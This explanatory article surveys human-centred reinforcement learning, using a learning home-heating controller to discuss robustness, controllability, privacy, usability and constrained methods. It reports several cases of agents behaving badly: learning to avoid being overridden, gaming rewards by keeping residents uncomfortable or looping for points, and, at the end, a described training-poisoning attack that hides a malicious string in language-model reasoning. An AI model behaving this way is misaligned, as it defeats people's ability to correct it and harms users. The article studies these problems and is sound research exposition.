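# Human-centred reinforcement learning: robustness, controllability, privacy and usability beside task performance

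## What does it mean to centre reinforcement learning on people?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. These agents play board games and video games and steer robots. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists the recommender systems of Netflix and Spotify among the commercial uses. Researchers usually judge an agent only by how much reward it collects. Human-centred reinforcement learning, in the broad sense of the term, also requires the agent to keep working when conditions change, stay under people's direction, avoid exposing the people whose data it learns from, and be usable by the people it serves.

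A home heating controller might read an indoor thermometer, an outdoor thermometer, a clock and a motion sensor in the hall, and decide every fifteen minutes whether to run the boiler. It works out its own timetable from when the residents get up, when the house empties and when somebody adjusts the dial.

### The agent and its reward

The usual mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, write it as five items, $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma\rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, the situations the agent can be in. For the controller, a state combines the two temperatures, the hour and whether anyone seems to be at home. $A$ is the set of actions, here boiler on or boiler off. The transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads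 to state $s'$, so it covers both how fast the room warms and how likely somebody is to walk in. $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step. A designer might make it the negative of the cost of the gas plus a penalty for each degree by which an occupied room falls short of comfortable. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects over time, with the discount applied:

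$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. An agent's task performance is its expected return on the task the designer trained it for. The discount factor $\gamma$ can change which action is best. Suppose heating the bedroom at six gives a reward of $-2$ immediately and a reward of $3$ for comfort one step later. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the sum is $-2 + 0.9 \times 3 = 0.7$, so the controller should warm the room in advance. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the sum is $-0.5$, so the controller should leave the heating off, and the residents get up in a cold room.

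Most methods work through estimates of value. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it follows $\pi$. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Two equations link them:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right]$$

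$\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities under $T$. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the average discounted value of the next state. An agent that had the action-values of the best policy could act perfectly by always picking the action with the highest value.

It does not know them at the start, because it has no direct access to $T$ or $R$. It has to try things, and this is exploration. The controller cannot learn that the residents would be content at 18 degrees without letting the room fall to 18 degrees at some point. Some of these trials turn out badly, and regret measures the loss: the return that the best policy would have earned, minus what the agent earned while it was still learning. Over $K$ days, with $s_k$ the state in which day $k$ begins, $\pi_k$ the policy the agent follows that day, $V^*$ the value under the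 best policy and each day treated as a task of its own, it is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[V^*(s_k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_k)\right]$$

If the best policy would earn 10 units a day and the controller's policies are worth 4, 7, 9 and 10 on its first four days, the regret is $6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 10$.

When the heating controller learns in a real house, its regret consists of cold mornings for the residents, whereas regret in a simulator only wastes computing time. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of the statistical problems of such applications, notes that the method's well-known successes come from areas where the agent can practise at length, in the target environment or a faithful simulator of it, and where little changes afterwards. In health care, tutoring and online recommendation, the risk of harming people, burdening them or driving them away limits how much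 the agent may explore. The heating controller belongs with this second group because no simulator of the household exists and the household changes its habits.

### An older and narrower meaning

The phrase "human-centred reinforcement learning" has another use, which anyone who looks it up will probably find first. MacGlashan and colleagues apply it to problems in which the rewards come from a human trainer instead of a fixed function $R$. The trainer praises or scolds the agent until it behaves as the trainer intends. *Human-Centered Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 survey by Li, Gomez and colleagues, also uses the phrase for learning from human feedback.

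The rewards people give depend on how the agent has been behaving, unlike the textbook reward $R$. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by recruiting people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. They told participants beforehand that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and for two rounds the dog acted accordingly. In the third round every dog behaved in the same mediocre way, and participants rated its first step on a scale from -50 to 50. On average they gave the step 9.8 if the dog had been bad, -18.3 if it had been alright and -10.8 if it had been good. The positive rating for the bad dog is less certain (the test was one-sided and the ratings varied widely), but the gap between the bad dog and the other two is significant at the 1% level. Participants were evidently rating improvement, so the researchers treat feedback as an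 estimate of the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which is how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour. Similarly, a resident who is delighted with 19 degrees after a week of 15 may well complain about 19 a month later, and a heating controller that treated both reactions as a fixed reward would learn the wrong behaviour.

Much of this work is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines it as learning from human feedback instead of an engineered reward function, and describes its role in training large language models as decisive.

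In the broad sense, human-centred reinforcement learning concerns what people need from an agent once it is acting among them, wherever its reward came from. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) divides some of these needs into those it treats as intrinsic to the agent (robustness, safety and generalisation) and "extrinsic" ones such as explainability, privacy and human trust. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in its summary of a 2022 paper, likewise uses "human-centered RL systems" to mean systems that can deal with real people in real situations, and blames slow progress towards them on overly simple models of human beings.

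Reinforcement learning can be called human-centred because it learns from people's feedback or because it meets needs such as control, privacy and usability, but the first does not guarantee the second. A heating controller could learn entirely from residents' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and still send a server data showing when the house is empty. Another could learn from a reward formula that an engineer wrote and still protect residents' privacy and be easy to override and understand.

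### Where people come in

Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, objects to the usual picture of an agent alone with its environment. Some researchers hold that maximising reward is enough to produce most of the abilities we call intelligence, but Taylor argues that people currently have to supply that reward, along with the states and actions. People also decide whether a problem suits reinforcement learning and formulate the decision process. This formulation takes judgement, because too many actions slow learning and too few prevent the agent from ever doing the task well. People then choose the algorithm and simulator, and may speed up learning with demonstrations or feedback. Finally, they decide whether the result is fit to release, and maintain it afterwards. The release decision matters because a policy with a high return can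 still be absurd, as with a boat Taylor mentions that got stuck in a loop of rewards and never completed its task.

Retzlaff and colleagues make the same case with four phases (development, learning, evaluation and deployment) and stress that projects go through them more than once. In their account, machine-learning specialists do most of the work at the beginning, experts in the field guide the learning and judge the result, and customers and end users decide where and how the agent will work. Their running example is a forestry robot that must identify trees, cope with rough ground, and deal with its operator or a bystander.

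These are arguments, not measurements, and they are not independent, because Taylor is also an author of the later survey. People can be involved at every stage and still produce a system that is bad for people, for example by writing a careless reward function. Taylor also allows that better algorithms may take over some of the work. The argument is still useful because it shows where people make the decisions that shape a system. Whoever includes the hall motion sensor in the controller's state settles most of what the system will know about the household before training begins. Similarly, someone who writes a single comfort penalty for the whole house has decided to count the person in the cold back bedroom only as part of an average.

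### Automation without loss of control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts automation and human control on separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. He traces the belief that more automation means less human control to a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, on which any gain in one is a loss of the other. At step 1 the computer offers no help, at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto its choice, and at step 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

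His most detailed example is a device that gives pain medication to hospital patients. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, so it ranks low on both automation and human control. A pump that sets doses from body sensors is more automated, but the patient has no say, and the sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A hand-held trigger gives the patient control, with a lockout of typically 6 to 10 minutes to prevent an overdose. He favours a design that keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, and explains why there is a limit.

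He does not recommend the high-high corner for everything. An airbag must deploy too quickly for anyone to be consulted, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. The makers of the Boeing 737 MAX left its automatic MCAS system out of the pilots' manual and did not train pilots to override it. An interlock that stops a drunk driver from starting a car rightly takes away control.

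Such examples prove that the combination is possible, but not that it is always available or comes without trade-offs. "High control" also remains a judgement, since Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to do. One of his examples is close to the heating controller. With a good thermostat, residents see the temperature and the setting, change the setting, hear the heating start, and can then forget about it. He adds that newer thermostats use machine learning to fit residents' schedules, but these are a harder case than he suggests. The old thermostat always applies the same rule, which a resident can learn in a day. A learning controller changes its rule, perhaps just after the resident has worked it out, and the resident cannot set the schedule with the temperature dial.

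A related dispute continues over whether people should regard such systems as tools or teammates. Shneiderman rejects the term "teammate". Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts that AI can be a collaborator, provided people keep the leading role and the final authority. Both agree on the practical demand that people remain in control.

### Four goals beside return

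Suppose that the controller did very well in testing. It can still go wrong in the house in at least four ways.

First, the afternoon sun warms the indoor thermometer, so it reads 22 degrees while the room is at 16, and the boiler stays off. This is a failure of robustness, which is how well performance holds up when the environment, the observations or other actors differ from those in training.

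Then a resident with a fever turns the heating up at three in the morning. Whether this works, and keeps working, depends on the system's controllability. The technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) defines this as the property that allows a controller to intervene in an AI system's functioning. The controller here is the authorised person or other outside agent who intervenes, not the device on the wall. Under the specification, a controllable system must be able to represent its state to the controller in a way that makes control possible, and it must accept and execute instructions that change that state.

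Both conditions concern the moment of intervention, but a learning agent keeps learning afterwards. The heating device could obey the dial tonight and, over the following weeks, learn to act so that nobody touches the dial. Controllability for such an agent therefore has to include interruptibility, which means that people can stop or override the agent without it learning to avoid or provoke this. The resident with the fever needs to be able to do so. Controllability also includes steerability, which means that people can change the agent's goal, or how it pursues that goal, without retraining it. A household would need this if it wanted to put thrift before comfort this winter.

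The third problem is the privacy of the occupancy data. A motion sensor's log shows when the house is empty, who works nights, and perhaps that somebody has stopped going out. Hiding the log may not be enough. *PEARL* (2024), a study of privacy in systems that adapt to individual people, points out that a cloud service could infer sensitive facts from the sequence of the agent's actions alone. A boiler that comes on at half past five every weekday, for example, reveals something about the household's routine. The strictest formal standard of protection is differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one person's data changes the distribution of a computation's output only slightly. The privacy parameter, epsilon, bounds this change, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection but more noise.

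Last, a resident comes home to a cold flat and cannot tell whether the boiler has broken down, the device is saving gas, or the device has not detected her. She buys an electric heater. Part 11 of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) defines usability as the extent to which specified users can use a system to achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which they achieve the goals. Efficiency is the resources they use, such as time, effort and money, relative to the results. Satisfaction is the extent to which their physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. The resident eventually gets warm, but she has spent extra money and is annoyed, so efficiency and satisfaction are poor.

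Usability differs from the other goals because, as ISO notes, it is an outcome of use and "not an attribute of a product". An engineer can test a finished policy's robustness without meeting any residents, by computing its return under each disturbance on a list and reporting the worst. The result depends on the list, but it is a fact about the policy. Differential privacy is a property of an algorithm, and a proof of it holds whichever household supplies the data. No such proof can show that the controller is usable, because the same device and software may suit a couple who enjoy reading graphs on their phones but be unusable for the man upstairs who has no phone. The only way to find out is to observe people using it.

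Controllability depends on both the system and the person using it, since an override can exist in the software but be out of reach for the person who needs it. ISO/IEC TS 8200 treats controllability as a property of the system, yet the first of its two conditions mentions what the controller is able to do, and a status light that the resident cannot interpret hardly meets that condition. According to the specification, ISO/IEC 25059 lists "user controllability" under usability and covers the interface, whereas TS 8200 is more about the functions behind it.

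Designers can build goals like these into an agent by adding terms to the reward, limiting expected costs, or using a filter to block certain actions. Doing so often reduces task performance under normal conditions. For example, a controller designed to allow for thermometer errors may burn more gas on ordinary days, when the thermometer is right.

### Which people?

"People" covers several parties with different interests. The designer chooses the reward and the sensors. The operator keeps the system running, and for the heating that could be a landlord or a service company. The user turns the dial and lives with the result. The people whose data the system learns from need not be users. For example, the motion sensor also detects a lodger who never touches the dial. Bystanders, such as the neighbour whose bedroom wall adjoins the boiler, have interests too. Standards bodies draw these lines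 differently. ISO counts as users the people who operate a system, use its output or maintain it, and includes those affected only indirectly in the wider category of stakeholders.

The goals mean different things to each party. To the service company, robustness may mean few breakdowns across ten thousand homes. A device that fails one winter in one unusual house barely affects that figure, but the failure is what matters to the people living there. The landlord may think of controllability as the power to cap the temperature from his office, but that cap limits the tenant's own control. The ISO/IEC specification explicitly "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". When two residents disagree about the bedroom temperature, one resident's override is a disturbance to the other.

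The same privacy setting can also affect people unequally. *adaPARL* (2023), which studies privacy in systems that adapt to people through connected devices, argues that a single privacy-aware model may give one person acceptable service and ruin it for another, because people differ, and that a setting that suits someone now may stop suiting them when their habits change. In the heating case, noise that blurs the hours of occupancy might make little difference to an office worker with a fixed routine, while a nurse on changing shifts would come home to a cold flat more often. The lodger gets the protection and may hardly notice any change in the heating. None of them can readily judge how much protection they have been promised, because, as *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* concedes, levels of privacy protection are not intuitive to people. A notice giving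 the value of epsilon would not tell the household who can tell when they are out.

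## How can a goal other than task reward be built into a learning agent?

Training ranks policies by their expected return, so a heating controller will not learn to obey the dial or protect the lodger's privacy just because its designer wants it to. If two policies earn the same return, training favours neither, even if one of them ignores every command from the residents. If ignoring a command raises the return by saving a little gas, training favours the policy that ignores it.

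*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when leaving something out of a machine's objective does harm. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but gives the machine an objective that mentions only some of them. The paper proves that if the optimisation settles, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could still score higher by slightly reducing an unmentioned attribute and spending the freed resources on a mentioned one, so the optimisation would not have settled.

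Their example is a ranking system for online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but suppose the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Take made-up starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four values are 5. The system then keeps shifting resources and, if no value can fall below zero, ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1. This is less than at the start, although a designer who looked only at the early results would have been pleased with them.

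The proof depends on competition for resources. Readable text on the controller's screen uses no gas, so training would not favour removing it, but would not produce it either.

### Can one reward hold every goal?

The obvious way to build in another goal is to add it to the reward, but researchers disagree about whether this can always work. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To earn that reward, the robot would need perception, memory, and even the social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess. They add that a scalar reward (a single number) can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

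The kitchen robot might well learn to manage children, but it would get the same reward whether it charmed or frightened them into leaving the kitchen. Silver and colleagues distinguish their claim, which is about abilities, from the older "reward hypothesis" that rewards can represent all goals. A designer who wants a controller to be obedient and protect privacy needs the reward hypothesis to be true.

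In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue for a vector reward, with a separate number for each goal. They point out that weighted sums miss some of the possible trade-offs, and that no scalar can represent certain preferences, such as a strict order of priority. Keeping the goals separate also helps when people change their minds, because the agent can learn about other trade-offs while it follows the current one. For this reason, some agents take the current preference as an input. Silver and colleagues consider the scalar problem the general one, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that it is a special case, because a scalar is a vector of length one.

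Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, instead ask what has to be true of a goal for a scalar reward to express it. They start from somebody's preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four of their conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, if only to be indifferent between them.
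- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: somebody who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if the apple is better than the banana and the banana better than the chocolate, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, about time. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends only on that step. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there is a reward $r$ for single steps such that

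$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $u(h)$ is how good the history $h$ is and $t \cdot h$ is the same history with step $t$ in front. With only the first four conditions a reward still exists, but computing it may take the entire history.

A strict order of priority violates continuity. Suppose a household puts emergency commands first and considers the gas bill only to break ties. Any gamble with even a tiny risk of an ignored emergency is then worse than a high bill, so there is no break-even point. Other goals violate the fifth condition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward based on the current state and action can express certain tasks. For instance, a household might want the study heated either in the morning or in the evening, but not both. Whether to heat it in the evening depends on whether it was heated in the morning, so the designer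 has to include that information in the state.

Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right that some goals cannot be expressed as a scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues show that anyone with such a goal violates at least one of the conditions, but the household with the strict priority does not seem foolish for violating one.

### Weighting the goals

The simplest way to add a goal is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose an engineer has trained four versions of the heating controller and measured each version's return and the percentage of the residents' commands it does not carry out. The engineer scores each version by its return minus a weight times this percentage.

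| Policy | Return | Commands not carried out (%) | Score with weight 0.5 | Score with weight 2 | Score with weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | **95** | 80 | 0 |
| B | 92 | 2 | 91 | **88** | 72 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | **80** |
| D | 84 | 1 | 83.5 | 82 | 74 |

A has the best score for any weight below 1, B for weights between 1 and 6, and C for weights above 6. D never comes first because it beats C only if the weight is below 4 and beats B only if the weight is above 8.

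Yet D is a reasonable choice, since no other policy is at least as good on both goals. All four policies belong to the Pareto front, the set of policies where any gain on one goal requires a loss on another. D lies in a concave part of this front, below the straight line from B to C. Vamplew and colleagues object to weighted sums because of such concave parts.

If training succeeds, a weight fixes the rate at which the agent trades one goal for another, but it does not guarantee a particular level of either. An engineer cannot tell from a weight of 0.5 that the controller will ignore one command in ten. Small changes in the weight can also have large effects. Moving it from 0.9 to 1.1 replaces A with B, which cuts ignored commands from 10% to 2% and lowers the return by 8 units.

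Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which an agent's movement depended on a weight of this kind. The researchers trained an agent to reach a goal behind two walls as fast as possible. It took the shortest path and scraped along the walls, which would look jarring in a video-game character. Acting as game designers, the researchers wanted a more central path, like one a human player might take, so they added a penalty for being close to the walls. When they weighted the penalty too heavily, the agent swung out too far. With a badly set combination of reward and penalty, it ignored the goal and went to the point farthest from the walls, because this earned the most reward. Too low a weight made no visible difference. Each new ratio they tried required another training run, which could take hours.

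The researchers also found it hard to write a formula for the style they wanted, so they had a person compare pairs of short clips and pick the better one. A neural network learned a style reward from these choices, and 50 comparisons were enough for this simple task. The style reward still outweighed the task reward at first, so they used potential-based reward shaping, which rewards the agent for the change in style from one step to the next. With this shaping, an agent that steps back and forth over a finishing line loses the reward it gained each time it steps back.

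Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged. This protects the task but limits the method's use for adding a second goal, because it cannot make a fully trained agent give up any speed for style. The more central path presumably came from training that stopped before the optimum, from ties between equally fast routes, or from a departure from exact potential-based shaping.

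Even a small extra reward can draw an agent away from its real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that gets a small reward for reaching an intermediate state on the way to its goal. If the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state after reaching the goal, it gets more reward on average by staying in the intermediate state. Similarly, a controller rewarded for every command it carries out could learn to keep the house slightly uncomfortable so that residents keep giving commands.

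A penalty or bonus also needs a measurable quantity, which is difficult to find for a goal such as personal autonomy. Du's *Human-Centric Reward Design* proposes rewarding assistive agents for human empowerment, which is roughly how much influence a person's actions have over what happens next. Empowerment is a proxy for autonomy, so an agent could increase it without giving people the kind of freedom they wanted.

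### Setting a limit

Residents may find it easier to say how many ignored commands they would put up with. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises return while keeping one or more expected costs below set limits:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

$J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected cost, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. Here the cost is the percentage of commands the policy does not carry out. A limit of 1% rules out A and B, and D has a higher return than C (84 against 80). The limit therefore selects D, which no weight could select.

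However, D is the best choice only if the controller has to stick to one of the four policies. Suppose it tosses a fair coin every morning and follows B on heads and C on tails. If residents give equally many commands on both kinds of day, the average return is $(92 + 80)/2 = 86$ and the controller fails to carry out $(2 + 0)/2 = 1\%$ of commands. The mixture meets the same limit as D, and its average return is 2 units higher. B exceeds the limit and C stays below it, so mixing them equally reaches it exactly. The best solution to a constrained problem can therefore be a randomised policy.

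Residents might still object to the mixture. It keeps to 1% over many days, but it ignores 2% on B days. A household that wants the controller to behave the same way every day could reasonably prefer D.

Constrained problems also do not fit the conditions for a scalar reward, as the mixture shows. Under the 1% limit, C is better than B because B breaks the limit. By independence, C should then also be better than an even mixture of B and C. But the mixture is better than C, because it stays within the limit and earns 86 while C earns 80. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a constraint violates continuity. Few residents would consider 1.1% a disaster and 1.0% fine, so a limit is often more a convenient instruction than an accurate account of what people value.

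Most algorithms for constrained problems turn the limit back into a penalty and adjust its weight during training. The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

If a policy breaks the limit, the bracketed term is positive, so increasing $\lambda$ can lower its score without bound. If the policy stays within the limit, its lowest score is its return, reached at $\lambda = 0$. The best policy under this formula is therefore the one with the highest return among those that stay within the limit.

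In practice, as *SGPC* (2026) describes, the algorithm trains one network to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost, and then alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier. In its basic form the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

where $\hat{J}_C$ is the cost measured in the latest round and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks while it has room to spare.

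In this example, the limit is 1%, the step size is 0.7, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and every round finds the best of the four policies for the current weight. The first round finds A, which is 9 percentage points over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 6.3. C is best at that weight and is 1 point under the limit, so $\lambda$ falls to 5.6. B is then best and is 1 point over, so $\lambda$ returns to 6.3. From then on, training alternates between B and C. The average over these rounds is as good as the coin toss, but an engineer who stops the training will install either B, which breaks the limit, or C, which gives up more return than necessary.

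The multiplier that balances the two is 6. With it, the formula gives B, C and every mixture of them a value of 86, which is the return of the best mixture, and gives D a value of 84. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) states the general result, called strong duality, that the constrained problem and its penalty version have the same value under suitable conditions, chiefly that some policy stays strictly within the limits. But the right multiplier does not determine which of the tied policies the engineer should use.

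Real policies change gradually, so their swings are smoother than in this example, but the instability is still a practical problem that much recent work tries to fix. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that an algorithm that solved for the multiplier exactly at each round would jump between extremes, a "bang-bang" response. They instead find the multiplier by a numerical search that avoids the jumps. An older remedy borrows the PID controller from engineering, which responds to the current excess and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated total. According to *CSPO* (2026), this reduces oscillation but leaves more settings to tune. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, find that PID versions still oscillate, and use a technique that estimates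 disturbances and cancels them. They report up to 74% fewer violations, so some violations remain even in the best case.

Researchers have extended the multiplier to newer kinds of agent. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method known for training language models in mathematical reasoning, scores each attempt against a group of attempts from the same starting point. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds limits to it. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to robot models, and *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies it to language-model agents in simulated clinical work. Both rescale reward and cost separately to a common scale before combining them, because otherwise whichever varies more within a group could dominate.

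All these methods limit an expected cost, which is an average. If the lodger gives one command in a hundred, a controller could therefore ignore all of her commands and still meet the 1% limit. The designer could instead set a separate limit for each person, or a limit that applies in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a limit in every state, which gives a stricter guarantee but requires a multiplier for each state. Strictness has another drawback, because methods that confine the agent to an estimated safe region are often too cautious and earn little reward, as *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) observes.

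### Blocking actions with a shield

In AIhub's *Extending the reward structure in reinforcement learning* (2026), the doctoral researcher Tanmay Ambadkar says that most constrained methods learn to be safe only after many violations during training. If the agent learned in a house, its residents would be exposed to all of these violations.

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. A heating shield might switch the boiler on whenever the house is cold enough for the pipes to freeze, even if the agent chose to leave it off. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, explain that a classical shield guarantees that an agent starting in a safe state never reaches a bad one, and that the shield never interferes with an agent that was already safe. Both guarantees hold for any policy, so an engineer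 can retrain the agent and keep the shield.

When some risk is unavoidable, a classical shield may block most actions, because it blocks any that could lead to a bad state. A common compromise is to block only actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. This does not guarantee that the total risk stays below a limit, because small risks can add up over several steps.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a harmless button and a disastrous one, and the rule allows a disaster with probability at most one half. A policy that presses the disastrous button in only one of the rooms obeys the rule, but a policy that presses it in both always ends in disaster. The shield has to act on the room the agent is in, without information about what the agent would have done in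 the other. To rule out certain disaster, it must block the button in at least one room, and it then interferes with a policy that obeys the rule by pressing the button only there. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that keep the safety guarantee and gradually permit more, although these can need large records of past behaviour.

A shield's guarantee also holds only within its model of the environment. If the afternoon sun heats the thermometer, both the shield and the policy receive a reading that is too high, and the pipes could freeze. When the transition probabilities are unknown, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for each and guards against the worst case within it. The agent's return recovers as more samples narrow the ranges. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from a fixed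 set of past data. Its guarantee holds with high probability, but the shield may be more cautious than necessary. Neither method would help with the faulty thermometer reading unless the data or the model allowed for such errors.

Other shields don't need a complete model, but their guarantees are weaker. *ProSh* (2025) relies on a learned estimate of risk, so its protection is only as good as that estimate, and its theory covers only environments without randomness. Shields built from logical rules typically check only one or a few steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends them to whole sequences of actions, and reports much safer training in simulated navigation, with no loss of task performance, compared with the step-by-step version.

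Ambadkar's method, RAMPS, learns a simple model of how the system moves, allows for nearly all of the model's prediction errors, and steers the agent away as it approaches a boundary. Ambadkar reports that it reduced violations by 90% and worked on systems with up to 348 state variables. It does not work from camera images, because nobody can write a safety rule in terms of individual pixels. Human-centred goals are often hard to write as rules too. An engineer who can define a frozen pipe would still struggle to define the states in which a resident feels watched.

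### Training conditions, the learning algorithm and the interface

A designer can also leave the reward alone and change what happens during training. If the thermometer is faulty on some training days, or if training always includes the worst disturbance from a chosen set, the agent earns a higher ordinary return by coping with these problems. Designers often make agents robust this way. But training does not reward the agent for coping with disturbances it never encounters there.

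The designer has to build differential privacy into the learning algorithm by adding noise to the learning process. The guarantee concerns what training would have produced from slightly different data. No record of the agent's behaviour in the house shows this, so the designer cannot reward the agent for meeting the guarantee or block violations of it. The noise protects only the data that pass through the noisy step, not a motion-sensor log that the service company also keeps on a server.

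Finally, people can supply goals through an interface. Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) argue in *Acting with Style*, the workshop paper behind the Microsoft experiment, that a ratio of two rewards means nothing to a game designer, who often does not write the agent's code. They would rather let the designer ask for a racing driver who finishes the level in 30 seconds and drives as recklessly as possible within that time.

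Microsoft Research built a scheduler that adjusts the weight of a style reward. The designer sets the lowest acceptable task reward, and the scheduler reduces the weight to zero as performance falls to that threshold. In the navigation task, the agent began with a task reward of 150, and the researchers tried five thresholds from 150 down to 110. Each time, the task reward settled at about the threshold, and the agent kept farther from the walls when the threshold was lower. With a threshold of 150, the agent could not give up any task reward and stayed close to the walls. This reverses the usual constrained problem, since the limit applies to the task reward and the agent maximises the other goal.

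Sometimes people cannot state a threshold either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the cost function itself from people's preferences, then uses a Lagrange multiplier to train the agent to satisfy the resulting constraint. That constraint may differ from what people meant.

An interface can control an agent's behaviour only if the policy responds to its settings, and it fails if people misread them. The Microsoft researchers took the role of designer themselves and had not yet run a user study, so they did not know whether game designers would find thresholds easier to use than weights.

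## What makes an agent robust, and how much performance does it cost?

An agent is only ever robust to particular kinds of problems, and problems can occur at several points in the decision process. For example, a heating controller that has learned to cope with a faulty thermometer may still fail when the boiler valve sticks.

The dynamics can change. If a builder fits new windows, the room warms faster than it did in training, so the transition function is different. The observations can be wrong, as when the afternoon sun makes the thermometer read six degrees too high. Actions can go wrong too, for example if the controller orders heat and the valve stays shut. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* covers all of these, along with uncertain rewards, in one objective:

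$$\max_\pi \; \min_{u \in U} \; J(\pi, u)$$

Here $u$ is whatever the designer is unsure of, $U$ is the set of values it might take, and $J$ is the expected return. The best policy is the one with the highest return when $u$ takes its worst value.

Corrupted rewards and training data harm an agent during training, because it learns from them. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) demonstrates this with language models trained by group relative policy optimisation. The reward depends mainly on the format of the text and whether the final answer is correct, so an attacker who contributes to the training can hide a malicious string in the reasoning before a correct answer. Because the method applies one score to the whole text, a high score also reinforces the malicious string, and the other participants' models learn it along with the solution.

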